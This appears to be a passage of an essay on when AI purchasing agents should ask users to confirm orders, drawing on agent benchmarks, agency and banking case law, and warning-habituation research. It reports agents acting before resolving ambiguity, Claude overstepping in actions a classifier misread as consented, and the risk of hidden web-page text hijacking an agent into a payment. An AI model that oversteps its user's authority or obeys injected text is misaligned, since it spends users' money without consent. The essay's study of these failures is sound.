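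A rule that treats everyone alike can also harm people who would have chosen well without it. *Libertarian Welfarism* (Korobkin, 2009) gives the example of an airbag regulation, which must apply to all car sales or none and so harms buyers who would sensibly have spent the money on something else. An agent can be more selective. If it asked only about orders that were unusual for the particular user, q might rise from 5% to 20%. The gain would then be $30 per user asked, and even a $10 burden would cost only $8. Choosing whom to ask is therefore more important than refining the wording of the question.

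### Regret, taste and insult

All of this depends on q, and regret is hard to observe, partly because people regret bad luck as well as bad choices. Estimates based on complaints and refund requests would therefore make q look larger after a bad result and smaller after a good one. A provider could get a better estimate by asking a small sample of users, some hours after the order but before the outcome, whether they would place it again. Their answers would still be imperfect, since people like to defend what they have done, but they would reflect second thoughts rather than bad luck.

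A more serious worry is that the agent may predict regret only because the user's tastes differ from most people's. A model could easily treat a $3,000 concert trip as a likely error because most people wouldn't pay that much. Even Sunstein, who defends using nudges to steer people without removing their options, writes in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics* that people who reject a nudge may have good reasons, since they may well know best how to live their own lives.

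The agent can reduce this problem by comparing an order with what the user has done or said before, rather than with what a prudent person would do. If the user said last week that she was saving for a deposit, the agent has a reason to mention it. The comparison will still flag a user's first large trip or first investment, however carefully planned, which is a good reason for the agent to accept the user's answer.

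Insult is also hard to measure in money. Someone who has thought about resigning for six months may resent being asked whether she is sure, and a figure of $2 doesn't show whether the question was respectful. Careful wording helps. "The market closes in ten minutes and this option expires on Friday" gives the user a reason to pause without questioning her judgment the way "Are you sure you can afford this?" does. Users should also be able to turn deliberation checks off.

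These replies don't give b a precise value. In the example above, asking is worthwhile if the burden is $2 but not if it is $10, and a designer may not know which figure is closer. The sensible default in that case is not to ask, since the user has given a clear order and the agent has no good evidence against it.

### Whether agents ask when they should

The rules are useful only if agents ask when they should, and experiments suggest that they often don't. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction and a proposed action. The model could choose to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. In a second experiment, the models carried out 48 of the tasks with simulated tools. Every model asked the user less often when carrying out the tasks than when judging the same cases, and for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite the rate fell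 from 47.5% to 4.2%.

The two settings differed in several ways, including that the acting model had to work out the action itself, so the cause is unclear. But a developer who shows a model proposed purchases and counts how often it recommends asking the user will probably overestimate how often it would ask when making purchases itself.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents' restraint with 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one task was fine to carry out and the other contained a reason to stop, such as a missing detail or conflicting instructions. To pass a pair, an agent had to complete the first task and either refuse or ask for clarification on the second. The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs. In the category for ambiguous actions, no model passed more than 53.3%. The paper predates the newest models, which may do better.

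The two studies differ on whether models take the possible loss into account. In Pochampally's judgment test, models chose to act less often when the action was irreversible, by 16.7 to 63.3 percentage points, although some of the paired scenarios also differed in other ways. Liu and colleagues found almost no extra caution on tasks that changed something. On flawed versions of tasks they had shown they could do, agents correctly stopped 57.2% of the time when the task changed something and 58.6% when it only asked for information. Models may therefore weigh reversibility when asked about it but give it much less weight while working, though the studies used different models and tasks.

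An agent may fail to ask about an ambiguity even when it notices it. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models often recognize that a question is ambiguous but rarely ask about it when they have to answer. They asked even less often when given retrieved documents. The study covers questions, not purchases, but this finding may also apply to shopping agents, which read a great deal before they act. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) reports a similar result from CAR-bench, where frontier models succeeded consistently on fewer than half of the tasks that required them to resolve an ambiguity, because they acted too early.

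In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that models that were only prompted to clarify either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. After a point, extra questions also stop improving results. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a model trained to ask relevant questions that users could answer matched GPT-5's performance on programming tasks while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

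Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, tested a rule much like the one for intent checks. Their agent compared the expected gain from asking a question with the effort the user would need to answer it, on tasks that included flight booking and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, with the largest advantage when questions took a lot of effort to answer. The results are encouraging for this approach, but an agent can apply the rule only as well as it can estimate its own chance of error.

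*AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that supplying the information agents asked for would raise their success rate on tasks with an unclear goal by about 15 percentage points, but would do little to stop them from breaking constraints.

Pochampally's most useful result for developers may be that models follow explicit rules well. When a written policy determined the right decision, three models averaged 97.3% to 100% accuracy across cases where they should act and cases where they should ask. A rule like "Ask before any payment over $10 that can't be refunded" is therefore likely to work better than "ask when appropriate." The policy cases were synthetic, so developers should still test the rule with the agent actually making purchases.

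The same study's results are a reason to keep the two checks separate. When a model had asked a simple permission question, a plain "yes" led it to act 97.5% of the time. That rate was 75.0% when the model had combined the permission question with a request for information, and 33.3% when it had asked about timing. "Do you want business class, and are you sure about the price?" can cause the same confusion, because a "yes" could answer either half.

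These experiments mostly concern unclear, conflicting or unauthorized actions. They don't show whether an agent can recognize a clear instruction that its user will regret, so there is much less evidence for having agents make deliberation checks ("Do you want this?").

### Previews and undo

The agent can often avoid asking. LookOut filled in an appointment with its best guess and let the user edit it before saving. When it couldn't identify a day, it opened the right week in the calendar and left the rest to the user. Horvitz called this "doing less" but doing it correctly, and thought users would less often have to go to the trouble of undoing the agent's actions.

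A shopping agent can do the same by filling the basket and leaving the last click to the user. The preview replaces an intent check if it shows the details that could be wrong. It can also replace a deliberation check, without implying that the user has chosen badly. If an agent writes a resignation letter and leaves it in the drafts folder, the employee has to decide again when he opens it and presses "send."

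An undo lets the user correct the agent after it acts instead of confirming beforehand. People often work this way with each other. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people following instructions rarely asked about ambiguous wording directly. They often did what seemed right, then signaled that they were ready for the next instruction or a correction. This makes sense when mistakes are easy to correct. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes an agent that makes the same choice by comparing the value of asking first with the value of acting and then responding to the user's correction.

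An undo can be better than asking first if users usually notice errors in time. Suppose the $200 purchase from the earlier example can be reversed for $5, and users notice 90% of errors in time. The expected loss from acting at once is 0.02 × (0.9 × $5 + 0.1 × $200) = $0.49. Asking first costs $0.17 and leaves an expected loss of $0.40 from missed errors, or $0.57 in all. Acting at once is slightly better, not counting the time users spend checking the receipt. If users noticed only half of the errors in time, the expected loss from acting at once would rise to $2.05, and the agent should ask first.

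An undo option can also replace a deliberation check, since users who have second thoughts can cancel and the others need do nothing. But users who regret the instruction have to come back without being prompted, so it is uncertain how often they will cancel.

The order of the steps also matters. In one of Liu and colleagues' tasks, seven models canceled a flight before they pointed out that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. A careful agent would confirm that a suitable new seat was available before giving up the old one. Some actions can't be undone. Once the manager has read the email or the match has kicked off, only a preview or a question beforehand could have helped.

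## What the law requires of someone who acts on another's orders

Courts have had to decide what brokers, bankers and assistants owe a client whose order is lawful but unwise. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) sets out most of the US principles. The institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, so the Restatement is not legislation, but courts often follow it. The Restatement defines an agent as a person who agrees to act on behalf of another person, the principal, and under the principal's control.

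### Warn, then obey

Four of a human agent's duties matter most when an order is risky:

- to act only within the authority the principal has given (§8.09);
- to comply with all of the principal's lawful instructions (§8.09);
- to act with care, competence and diligence (§8.08);
- to pass on information that the agent has reason to know the principal would want (§8.11).

The wording of the last two follows Open Casebook's *Agency Law*, a teaching text.

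Suppose a client tells a travel agent to buy a cheap fare, and the agent notices that it is non-refundable. The agent should mention this, because the client would probably want to know. If the client still wants the ticket, the agent should buy it, because an instruction must be lawful to bind the agent, but it need not be prudent. The agent also has a general duty to act loyally for the principal's benefit (§8.01). Since an agent by definition works under the principal's control, the more natural reading of this duty is that the client decides what counts as a benefit, though it could also be read as permission to protect clients from themselves.

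Sometimes the client needs no warning. Under §8.06, an agent who wants the client's consent to something otherwise disloyal, such as taking a commission from the seller, must disclose the material facts, except those the client has said they already know or don't wish to know. By analogy, an AI agent need not warn a user who writes "I know the fare is non-refundable." Mill's argument for labels on poison rules out an exception for people who don't wish to know.

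The rules on authority also give intent checks a legal basis. An agent has authority only if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes that the principal wants the action taken (§2.01). Someone who has placed £5 bets for a client for years and then receives a note saying £500 has reason to doubt that the client meant £500, and should ask. In the casebook's example, an employee whose boss asks for a cup of coffee probably has no authority to buy a $12,000 espresso machine.

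In *Koricic v. Beverly Enterprises*, a less obvious case reprinted in the casebook, Frank Koricic signed the papers when his elderly mother entered a nursing home. They included an optional agreement to take disputes to arbitration instead of court. The Nebraska Supreme Court held that his mother had authorized him to sign whatever admission required, but not to give up her right to a trial. An AI agent that accepts optional insurance or an arbitration clause during checkout would make much the same mistake.

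When circumstances change, an agent's authority ends if the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer agree (§3.09). If a user orders a $200 flight and the fare has risen to $900 by the time the agent reaches the payment page, the agent should check with the user before paying.

A principal's evening of drinking would not end the agent's authority, because a loss of capacity does so only once the agent has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has found the principal incapable (§3.08). But people can act through an agent only if they would have the capacity to act in person (§3.04), so an order from someone too drunk to make a contract may be invalid from the start.

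An agent who is unwilling to carry out an order can resign. The resignation ends the agent's authority as soon as the principal has notice of it, even if the two had agreed otherwise (§3.10), although an agent who breaks a contract by leaving may owe damages. Because the principal must have notice, the agent can't quietly leave the job undone. A user who wrongly believes that an AI agent has sold her options won't try to sell them another way.

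### The client who lost $215 million

Henryk de Kwiatkowski, the founder of an aircraft business, sued his broker for failing to warn him about trades he had ordered himself. In late 1994 he used futures contracts worth $6.5 billion to bet that the dollar would rise against four currencies. According to the Second Circuit's *De Kwiatkowski v. Bear, Stearns & Co.* (2002), his profit had reached $228 million by December 21. He then lost $112 million, $98 million and $70 million on three days. After the last loss, on January 19, he was still $34 million ahead. He carried on, and by March 6 he had a net loss of $215 million.

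A jury found Bear Stearns negligent and awarded a client $111.5 million, or $164.5 million with interest. The appeals court reversed the judgment. The client's account was nondiscretionary, so the firm made only the trades he authorized. The court held that a broker for such a client must execute each order competently and give honest and complete information when recommending a trade. The broker has no duty to monitor the account or volunteer warnings between trades, and does not take on that duty by giving occasional advice.

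The court recognized an exception for clients who depend on the broker because their faculties are impaired, the relationship is unusually close, or they are so unsophisticated that the broker effectively controls the account. Kwiatkowski was "the very opposite" of such a client. He had lost nearly $70 million on currencies before trading them at Bear Stearns, and had signed documents warning him that he could lose more than he put up. The court added that further warnings could not have changed the result, because by January 19 he knew the risks from experience.

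This decision supports silence less strongly than the size of the loss suggests. Kwiatkowski did not claim that the firm withheld information material to a particular trade, and the court listed such omissions among the grounds on which other brokers had been liable. Someone putting $40,000 into options for the first time also has much less experience than Kwiatkowski had. If that person accepts whatever an AI system proposes, the situation starts to resemble the exception for dependent clients, although the court was considering human brokers.

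The ruling also gives firms less reason to worry that careful internal rules will create new legal duties. Kwiatkowski cited evidence that Bear Stearns's own practice was to do a new risk analysis whenever a client's position changed materially. The court refused to turn that practice into a legal duty, because doing so would punish firms for setting standards higher than the law requires. A developer could make the same argument about an internal policy of having its agent ask before making large purchases.

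### The bank that asked twice

In 2018 criminals persuaded Fiona Philipp and her husband to move £700,000 from her Barclays account to accounts in the United Arab Emirates that they believed were safe. Before each of the two payments, the bank phoned her to confirm that she had made the request and wanted to go ahead, and both times she said yes. She later sued the bank, arguing that it should not have paid if it had reasonable grounds to believe she was being deceived.

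In *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023), the UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument. When an account is in credit and the customer's instruction is clear, the bank must carry it out promptly unless the two have agreed otherwise. It is not for the bank to judge whether the payment is wise, and refusing to make it would be a breach of duty. The court let Mrs Philipp pursue a separate claim that Barclays had been too slow in trying to recall the money. It left the question of who should bear such losses to regulators and Parliament, which had just legislated for a reimbursement scheme that did not cover international payments.

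The bank still owes a duty of care, but a narrower one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Supreme Court clarifies the scope of Quincecare duty for financial institutions* (2023) explains that the duty applies to interpreting and carrying out instructions, so it arises only when an instruction is unclear or leaves the bank a choice. In the terms used for AI agents, English law can require a bank to make an intent check but not a deliberation check.

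The phone calls also show that asking questions may not reveal a fraud. Mrs Philipp answered truthfully but was wrong about where the money was going. The law did not require the bank to warn her that criminals often tell people to move savings to a "safe account", although such a warning might have given her reason to think again.

The outcome could differ when an AI agent sends the payment order. Mrs Philipp relied on *Barclays Bank v Quincecare*, an earlier case about payments ordered by a customer's representative. In such cases, a bank with reasonable grounds to suspect that the representative is defrauding the customer must check before paying, because nobody authorizes a representative to defraud them. The Supreme Court held that this reasoning did not apply to Mrs Philipp because she had given the order herself. An AI agent, however, gives the order on the customer's behalf, as a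 representative does. If hidden text on a web page caused the agent to order a transfer, the customer would not have authorized it. It is an open question whether the courts would treat a hijacked AI agent like a dishonest representative.

### Gamblers who wanted someone to stop them

Graham Calvert, a compulsive gambler, began betting by telephone with William Hill in May 2006. In June he asked the bookmaker to exclude him from telephone betting for six months, according to New Law Journal's *Law reports* (2009). William Hill agreed but failed to exclude him. Calvert lost about £2 million in the second half of the year.

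The High Court found that William Hill took on a limited duty of care to Calvert, a gambler, by agreeing to exclude him, and that it breached that duty. *Calvert v William Hill Credit Ltd*, a note by the law firm Olswang, reports that he still recovered nothing because the judge concluded that he would have ruined himself anyway. The Court of Appeal upheld the result. A summary of *Calvert v William Hill Credit Ltd* (2008) published at the time says that William Hill's duty was to stop him from placing telephone bets with it, not to stop him from gambling altogether, and that he would probably have placed ruinous bets with other bookmakers.

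In *Kakavas v Crown Melbourne* (2013), Harry Kakavas claimed that the casino had acted unconscionably by exploiting his gambling problem, not that it had been careless. The High Court of Australia rejected the claim, finding that he could make decisions in his own interest, including the decision not to gamble, and that a business's indifference to a customer's welfare does not amount to exploitation.

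In a later English case, a Mr Gibson sued Betfair over £1,480,728.84 he had lost in ten years, mostly on football matches. CMS's *High Court dismisses claim against Betfair* explains that the court followed *Calvert* and held that gambling operators owe their customers no general duty of care. According to the law firm Wiggin, the judge called the claimed duty "doubly exceptional" because it would have made Betfair responsible for a loss that was purely financial and that Gibson had caused himself. Operators still have duties under licensing rules, and Clifford Chance (2025) notes that they must also intervene when they know, or should know, that a customer is a problem gambler.

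*Calvert* matters most to a designer because it distinguishes a promise to a customer from an internal policy. William Hill owed Calvert the exclusion it had agreed to, whereas Bear Stearns did not owe Kwiatkowski a new risk analysis merely because its own practice called for one. If a user tells an agent not to place any bets for six months and the agent confirms the block, the provider should treat it as a commitment and enforce it outside the model, where a later instruction can't undo it. It should do so even though it might escape damages for a failed block if the user could easily have bet elsewhere.

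### Where regulation requires more

Courts in these cases mostly left customers to bear the consequences of their own orders. Financial regulators have required more of firms, especially when a firm influences the customer's choice or sells something complicated.

| Rule | When it applies | What the firm must do | Can the customer go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Regulation Best Interest | A broker recommends a securities trade or strategy to a retail customer | Act in the customer's best interest, use reasonable care, and deal with conflicts of interest | Yes |
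| UK and EU appropriateness tests | A firm sells a complex product, such as an option, without giving advice | Ask about the customer's knowledge and experience, and warn if the product looks inappropriate | Generally yes |
| UK and EU execution-only rules | A customer asks, on their own initiative, for a simple product such as a listed share | Tell the customer that it is not assessing whether the product is appropriate | Yes |
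| UK Consumer Duty | A regulated financial firm serves retail customers | Avoid causing foreseeable harm, among other things | Generally yes, if the customer understands and accepts the risk |

Regulation Best Interest applies only if the firm made a recommendation. It doesn't cover a customer who names an option contract and tells the broker to buy it, but it probably covers one who asks what to buy and receives a suggestion. A conversation with an AI agent can move from the first case to the second within a few messages. For example, the user says he wants to profit from a rise in a share price, the agent finds three contracts and describes one as the best fit, and the user says "buy that." If a broker provides the agent, it would be hard to argue that the broker only executed an order.

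The appropriateness test is the closest legal rule to "warn, then obey." The firm assesses only whether the customer has the knowledge and experience to understand the risk, not whether he can afford to lose $40,000 or will regret the trade. An experienced options trader who is drunk and chasing losses would therefore pass, while a careful beginner would get a warning. The beginner could usually trade anyway, although in the UK the firm may decide not to proceed.

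The Consumer Duty, which the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) introduced in 2023, is broader because it covers how a firm designs and sells its products as well as individual transactions. A trading app whose agent repeatedly led beginners into options trades they didn't understand could breach it even if each user pressed "confirm." The duty does not make firms cover losses from risks that customers knowingly accepted. Customers can't sue for damages simply because a firm breached the duty, so the FCA does most of the enforcing. Individuals can still take complaints to an ombudsman.

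These rules apply to financial firms and services. They do not cover a general-purpose AI company merely because its product can click through a broker's website, though the company may need authorization if it gives investment advice or arranges trades itself. None of the rules covers an ordinary flight booking or a resignation email.

### An AI agent is not an agent in law

The Restatement's definition of agency requires two persons, and a legal person must be able to hold rights and bear duties. A company qualifies, but a language model does not. The Restatement's official commentary treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. A user therefore can't sue the model for breach of loyalty, and the model holds no legal position that it could resign from.

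Users can still be bound by what the software does. Most US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which automated systems can form a contract even if no human reviewed their actions. So the law lets an AI agent commit its user, which is one of a human agent's main powers, without placing the matching duties on it.

Those duties could fall on the company that provides the AI agent. A provider that offers to shop, pay and write on a user's behalf has arguably agreed to act for that user and follow the user's directions, which is close to the Restatement's definition of agency. Terms of service that deny any agency relationship would not necessarily prevent one. In *Koricic*, the court said that words, conduct and circumstances can create such a relationship whatever the parties call it.

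The company can reasonably reply that it has supplied a tool, as the maker of a tax program does, and that nobody at the company knows about the order or has agreed to carry it out. The user controls the errand from start to finish. This argument is stronger for software that a user installs and configures than for a hosted service whose provider decides when to ask the user, which trades to refuse and which sellers to show first.

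Terms of service usually make the user responsible for the outcome, as Anthropic's do for purchases by its browser agent. This makes sense between the user and an airline that sold a non-refundable seat in good faith and should be paid. But it doesn't settle whether the provider should have built the agent to mention that the seat was non-refundable. Providers commonly limit their liability for that too, though local consumer law determines how far they can.

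### Whether to import the duty to warn

The best reason to apply the duty to inform to AI agents is that they are in the same position that gave rise to it. The agent has seen the fare conditions, and the user often has not. A human assistant who read them and booked without mentioning them would have breached that duty. Models in the SEAM experiments often failed to mention hazards in the same way. The user's loss is the same whether or not the assistant is a legal person.

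Software also weakens one of the traditional reasons for limiting the duty. *De Kwiatkowski* cites a Mississippi court's reasoning that a broker could not physically tell every customer every fact that might affect their investments. A program that already reads the news and holds a list of the customer's positions could come much closer to doing so.

Another reason for the limit still applies. The Second Circuit cited a court's concern that, under a broad duty, any customer who lost money could find some fact the broker had not passed on and testify, with hindsight, that it would have changed his mind. A provider facing such claims would have a strong reason to warn about everything, and users would soon stop reading the warnings. The provider would also have a reason to collect information about each user's savings, debts and moods, to prove it had known what to mention. Courts would also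 have to decide, without a settled professional standard, what a competent AI agent normally notices.

*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes a stronger form of protection, in which conversational agents owe users a trustee's loyalty. Loyalty suits conflicts of interest, such as an agent steering its user toward a hotel that pays the provider a commission, but it is a less natural source of rules for obeying orders. A trustee generally manages property by their own judgment and need not follow the beneficiary's instructions, whereas an agent works under the principal's control. The adviser that the proposal describes is closer to an agent than to a trustee. A legislature that used the word "trustee" without that qualification could give providers an excuse to overrule their customers.

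A narrow duty would avoid most of these problems. Before the commit point, the provider would have to ensure that the agent discloses any serious drawback it came across while carrying out the order, unless the user has shown that they already know about it or don't want to hear it. The agent would then either do as the user asked or say clearly that it won't. It would not have to predict the market, watch the account between trades or judge whether the purchase was wise. For the non-refundable flight, the duty would require one sentence about the fare conditions. An angry resignation letter would often require no warning, because the agent may know nothing about the decision that the employee doesn't.

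## Asking for confirmation so that the user reads it

A note about cancellation terms helps a traveller only if he reads it before he presses "yes", and he may skip it if he has already approved thirty requests from the same agent that day. People pay less attention to a warning or prompt the more often they see it, an effect called habituation. Computer security researchers have studied habituation for years, because browsers and phones used approval prompts long before agents did.

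### Five warnings a day are enough

When a person first sees a warning, the brain forms a model of it. If the next warning matches the model, the brain responds less. Vance, Kirwan and colleagues measured this in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*. They scanned the brains of 15 people for half an hour on each of five consecutive days while tracking their gaze. Attention to the warnings dropped sharply the second time people saw them and kept falling during the week, though it partly recovered between days. The researchers conclude that this habituation is automatic, not willful carelessness. Telling users to pay more attention is therefore unlikely to help much.

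Each participant saw 260 images a day, far more than a shopping agent would show. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues added a more realistic test. For three weeks, 102 students installed and ranked three apps a day on their own phones. Before each download, the student saw a list of the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to reject any app whose list included permission to charge purchases to their credit card, delete their photos, record sound at any time or sell their browsing data.

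The students saw fewer than five lists a day on average. Those whose lists always looked the same rejected 87% of the risky apps at the start and 55% after three weeks. An agent that asks five questions a day could plausibly lose its user's attention just as fast. But the students were applying someone else's rule to apps they didn't particularly need, and people guarding their own money might stay alert longer.

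After a day or more without warnings, students' odds of rejecting a risky app roughly doubled, though this estimate is imprecise.

Even if an agent seldom asks for confirmation, users may ignore its requests because other software has made them used to dismissing notifications. Kirwan, Anderson and colleagues, in *Using fMRI to Measure Stimulus Generalization of Software Notification to Security Warnings*, examine whether habituation to frequent notifications carries over to rare warnings. If it does, users will give less attention to a payment question that looks like every other pop-up, even the first time they see it. An agent's request to spend money should therefore look different from its request to open a website.

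### Changing the form and blocking the button

Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, designed a warning that changes its appearance. Brain scans and mouse tracking indicated that people habituated to it less than to a conventional warning. In the three-week phone experiment, some students saw permission lists that varied among 16 designs, half of them animated. Their rejection rate still fell, from 87% to 76%, but it ended well above the 55% for students who saw unchanging lists.

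Another approach is to draw the user's attention to the most important line. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues tested dialog features called attractors. Some were only visual, while others temporarily blocked the dangerous choice so that the user would look at the important text first. To test habituation, the researchers had people answer the same dialog many times and then changed its text. According to the review by Vance and colleagues, only 14% of participants noticed the change immediately.

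In *Harder to Ignore?*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues later called that experiment artificial, since few people answer the same dialog so many times in a row. Their follow-up compared four levels of exposure, and showing the dialog more often cut the share of people who noticed the change to about a third.

An agent could use the blocking method by keeping the "pay" button inactive until the user types the amount. This would be a small nuisance once a month, but users would find it infuriating on every grocery order, and they would probably learn to type the amount without thinking. The method is therefore best kept for rare payments.

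### What browser warnings got right

People do heed some warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analyzed more than 25 million warnings shown to Firefox and Chrome users during normal browsing. The table gives the share of warnings that users clicked through to reach the site anyway. A certificate warning means the browser could not verify the site's identity.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
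|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate problem | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Malware and phishing warnings were almost always correct. Certificate warnings often appeared on harmless sites that had been set up badly, so ignoring them was sometimes reasonable. Chrome also repeated its certificate warning on every visit, while Firefox by default remembered that the user had accepted the site. The data can't show how much each of these differences mattered, and they come only from people who had agreed to share usage statistics. But they are consistent with people learning which warnings are usually false alarms. An agent that asks many needless questions would likewise teach its user that its questions are usually false alarms.

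The time people took to decide also supports this. Of the Chrome users who clicked through a certificate warning, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds, while 47% of those who turned back did so within 3.5 seconds. Users also clicked through the most common certificate error faster and more often than the rarer ones.

Extra clicks did little to deter people. Of the Firefox users who had made the first two clicks needed to get past a certificate warning, 84% also made the third. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once and then click through the remaining steps. Adding a second "Are you sure?" after an agent's question about a payment would probably deter people no better.

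Users opened the link to Chrome's explanation of the certificate problem in only 1.6% of cases. Chrome also named the specific error in the warning's main text, and the click-through rate ranged from 57% for an expired certificate to 82% for one from an unknown issuer. Firefox named the error only in a later dialog, where confirmation rates varied much less. An agent should therefore state a fare's "no refund" condition in the question itself, not behind a link to the terms.

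Google's designers later gave Chrome's certificate warning a red lock and a yellow background. eWeek's *Google Study Shows Users Fail to Understand Security Warnings* reports that this "opinionated design" increased the share of users who followed the browser's advice. The technique suits warnings meant to steer people away from a dangerous site, but it suits an agent less well when only the user's own money is at risk, because there is no right answer to push the user toward. The agent should make the non-refundable condition easy to see and make "buy" and "don't buy" equally easy to press.

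### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

Anthropic's August 2026 study of Claude Code tested whether users become habituated to an agent's own questions. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

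Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) caught the command. Anthropic's classifier, the automated check used in auto mode, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that the classifier had allowed. Using both would have caught 943 (89.6%), so human review added very little to the automated check.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. In the earlier purchase example, where the agent is wrong 2% of the time and an answer costs the user $0.17, this drop would raise the smallest loss that justifies asking from about $49 to about $167.

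Fatigue during the session can't be the whole explanation, since testers approved more than four in five dangerous commands even early on. They may have already been in the habit of approving, failed to understand the command, or cared little about a project that wasn't theirs. Of these three causes, asking less often would help only with habit.

The 97% approval rate in ordinary use doesn't by itself prove that users aren't reading, because a careful user would also approve 97% of the actions if 97% of them were fine. The test with the swapped command is better evidence because the right answer was known.

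Users are much more critical of plans, in which Claude describes what it intends to do before it starts, than of permission prompts. They reject 39% of plans, which suggests that they read them and form an opinion. A rejection may only mean that the user prefers another approach, so 39% is not the rate at which users catch errors. A plan comes once per task and describes the work in terms the user cares about, whereas a permission prompt may contain a single line of code.

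Too many prompts can also lead people to turn them off, including the important ones. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point used the mode that skips permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permissions skipped.

There are reasons to be cautious about these results. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so a low score for human reviewers supported its decision. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, and someone risking their savings might look harder. Reading a command also takes more technical knowledge than reading a price. A well-written payment question could therefore do much better than 13.6%, although nobody has yet run the same test on shoppers.

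The larger limitation is that the testers had not asked for the dangerous command. The study therefore measures how well people catch an agent's error, not whether a question would make them reconsider their own request.

### Writing the question

The lecture slides *Usable Security Warnings* include a checklist for designers, who should make sure that a prompt is necessary, explained, actionable and tested. To judge necessity, they should consider whether the software could remove or postpone the user's decision. An agent can search, compare fares and fill a basket without asking anything. Most of its questions can wait until the commit point, when the price is final and the agent knows the terms.

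Some errands need the user's approval at several points. If a trip needs a flight, a hotel and an airport transfer, a user who gets three payment questions in ten minutes may approve the third without reading it. The agent should present one plan with all three amounts, and ask again only if a price or condition changes. The rate at which users reject Claude's plans suggests that they would look at this one, though that figure comes from coding.

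The plan has to be specific, because the agent will later treat the user's approval as permission to pay. In an earlier Anthropic test, a classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said or approved earlier as consent. Approval of "Book my trip" is much easier to misread in this way than approval of "Pay $200 to this airline for this flight."

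Timing also affects whether users read a warning. Pindrop, a voice-security company, reported on a talk in which Vance described working with Chrome engineers to show warnings at natural pauses, such as after a video ends or while a page loads. People ignored these warnings significantly less. An agent could likewise wait until the user has finished a call before asking about a payment, unless the fare is about to expire.

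Here is a purchase prompt that does almost everything wrong:

> Your assistant needs your permission to continue.
>
> Proceed with this action?
>
> [Yes] [No]

The user can't tell what the action is, how much it costs or who gets the money. The prompt would look the same for a $5 sandwich as for a $5,000 holiday, so users have no reason to read it after the first few times. A better version would be:

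> Pay $200 to Northway Air?
>
> Chicago to Denver, Friday 14 May, 6:10 a.m., one adult in coach.
>
> No refunds or changes after you pay.
>
> You didn't choose a time. This is the cheapest flight that day.
>
> [Pay $200] [Change the flight] [Don't buy]

The amount and the recipient come first, so a user who reads only one line still learns the essentials. The refund condition has its own line. The prompt also shows what the agent guessed, since errors are most likely there and only the user knows the answer. "Pay $200" describes what the button does, and "Change the flight" lets the user correct a detail without abandoning the purchase. Ordinary software should fill in the values, as in the CHEQ proposal.

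The confirmation prompt includes only details that could change the user's answer. It omits the aircraft type and the booking reference, which would just make the refund condition harder to find.

A provider should save unusual confirmation prompts for payments that are rare, large and hard to reverse, such as $8,000 to someone the user has never paid before. Such a prompt could have a different layout and ask the user to type the amount. The phone experiment suggests that this would hold attention better than a familiar box, but the effect depends on novelty. If every prompt looks different, users will also find it harder to tell a real one from a fake.

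The provider still has to find out whether people read the prompt. It could copy Anthropic's method by recruiting users for a test in which no money moves, changing the recipient or amount in one prompt, and counting how many users notice. That would measure how often its own customers catch an error, which an approval rate can't do.

### Warnings that websites show to agents

Websites often show warnings before a customer buys something or moves money. A bank may ask whether someone has told the customer to move the money, and a broker may require a tick beside "I understand that I could lose my entire investment". The designers expected a person to read these warnings, but when an agent uses the site, the user sees them only if the agent passes them on.

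Sometimes the agent misses the warning too. In *A Design System for Agent-Friendly Interfaces*, Gao (2026) distinguishes what a page displays from the underlying structure that many agents read, such as a list of buttons with their names and states. A person may notice a red banner that barely appears in that structure. Gao gave agents the same tasks in nine versions of common web components. The agents completed 19 of 27 attempts involving a dialog box, but only 10 of 27 involving a toast, a message that pops up briefly. The samples are small, but a website that puts an important condition in a toast can't rely on an agent to find it.

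Gao tested seven established design principles on three models as part of work on Affora, a design system meant to make websites work for both people and agents. Adding confirmation steps increased the work the agents needed to do to finish a task. Gao did not measure whether the confirmations made anyone safer, so the result is no reason for a shop to remove them. The study also used only small and mid-tier models and had no human participants.

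It is still useful to know how many steps a confirmation adds, because one that the agent clicks through may protect nobody. A confirmation could help if it made the agent reconsider, as the question before booking sometimes did in SEAM, or if the agent passed it on to the user. One of Affora's rules, "reversal over confirmation", favors a way to undo an action over an extra question. That would work better for buying returnable shoes than for making a bank transfer, which can be hard to undo.

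If an agent relayed every warning, users would pay less attention to each one, which is the problem that habituation research describes. The agent should sort warnings by whether they concern this particular order, whether the user already knows what they say, and whether only the user can answer the questions they raise.

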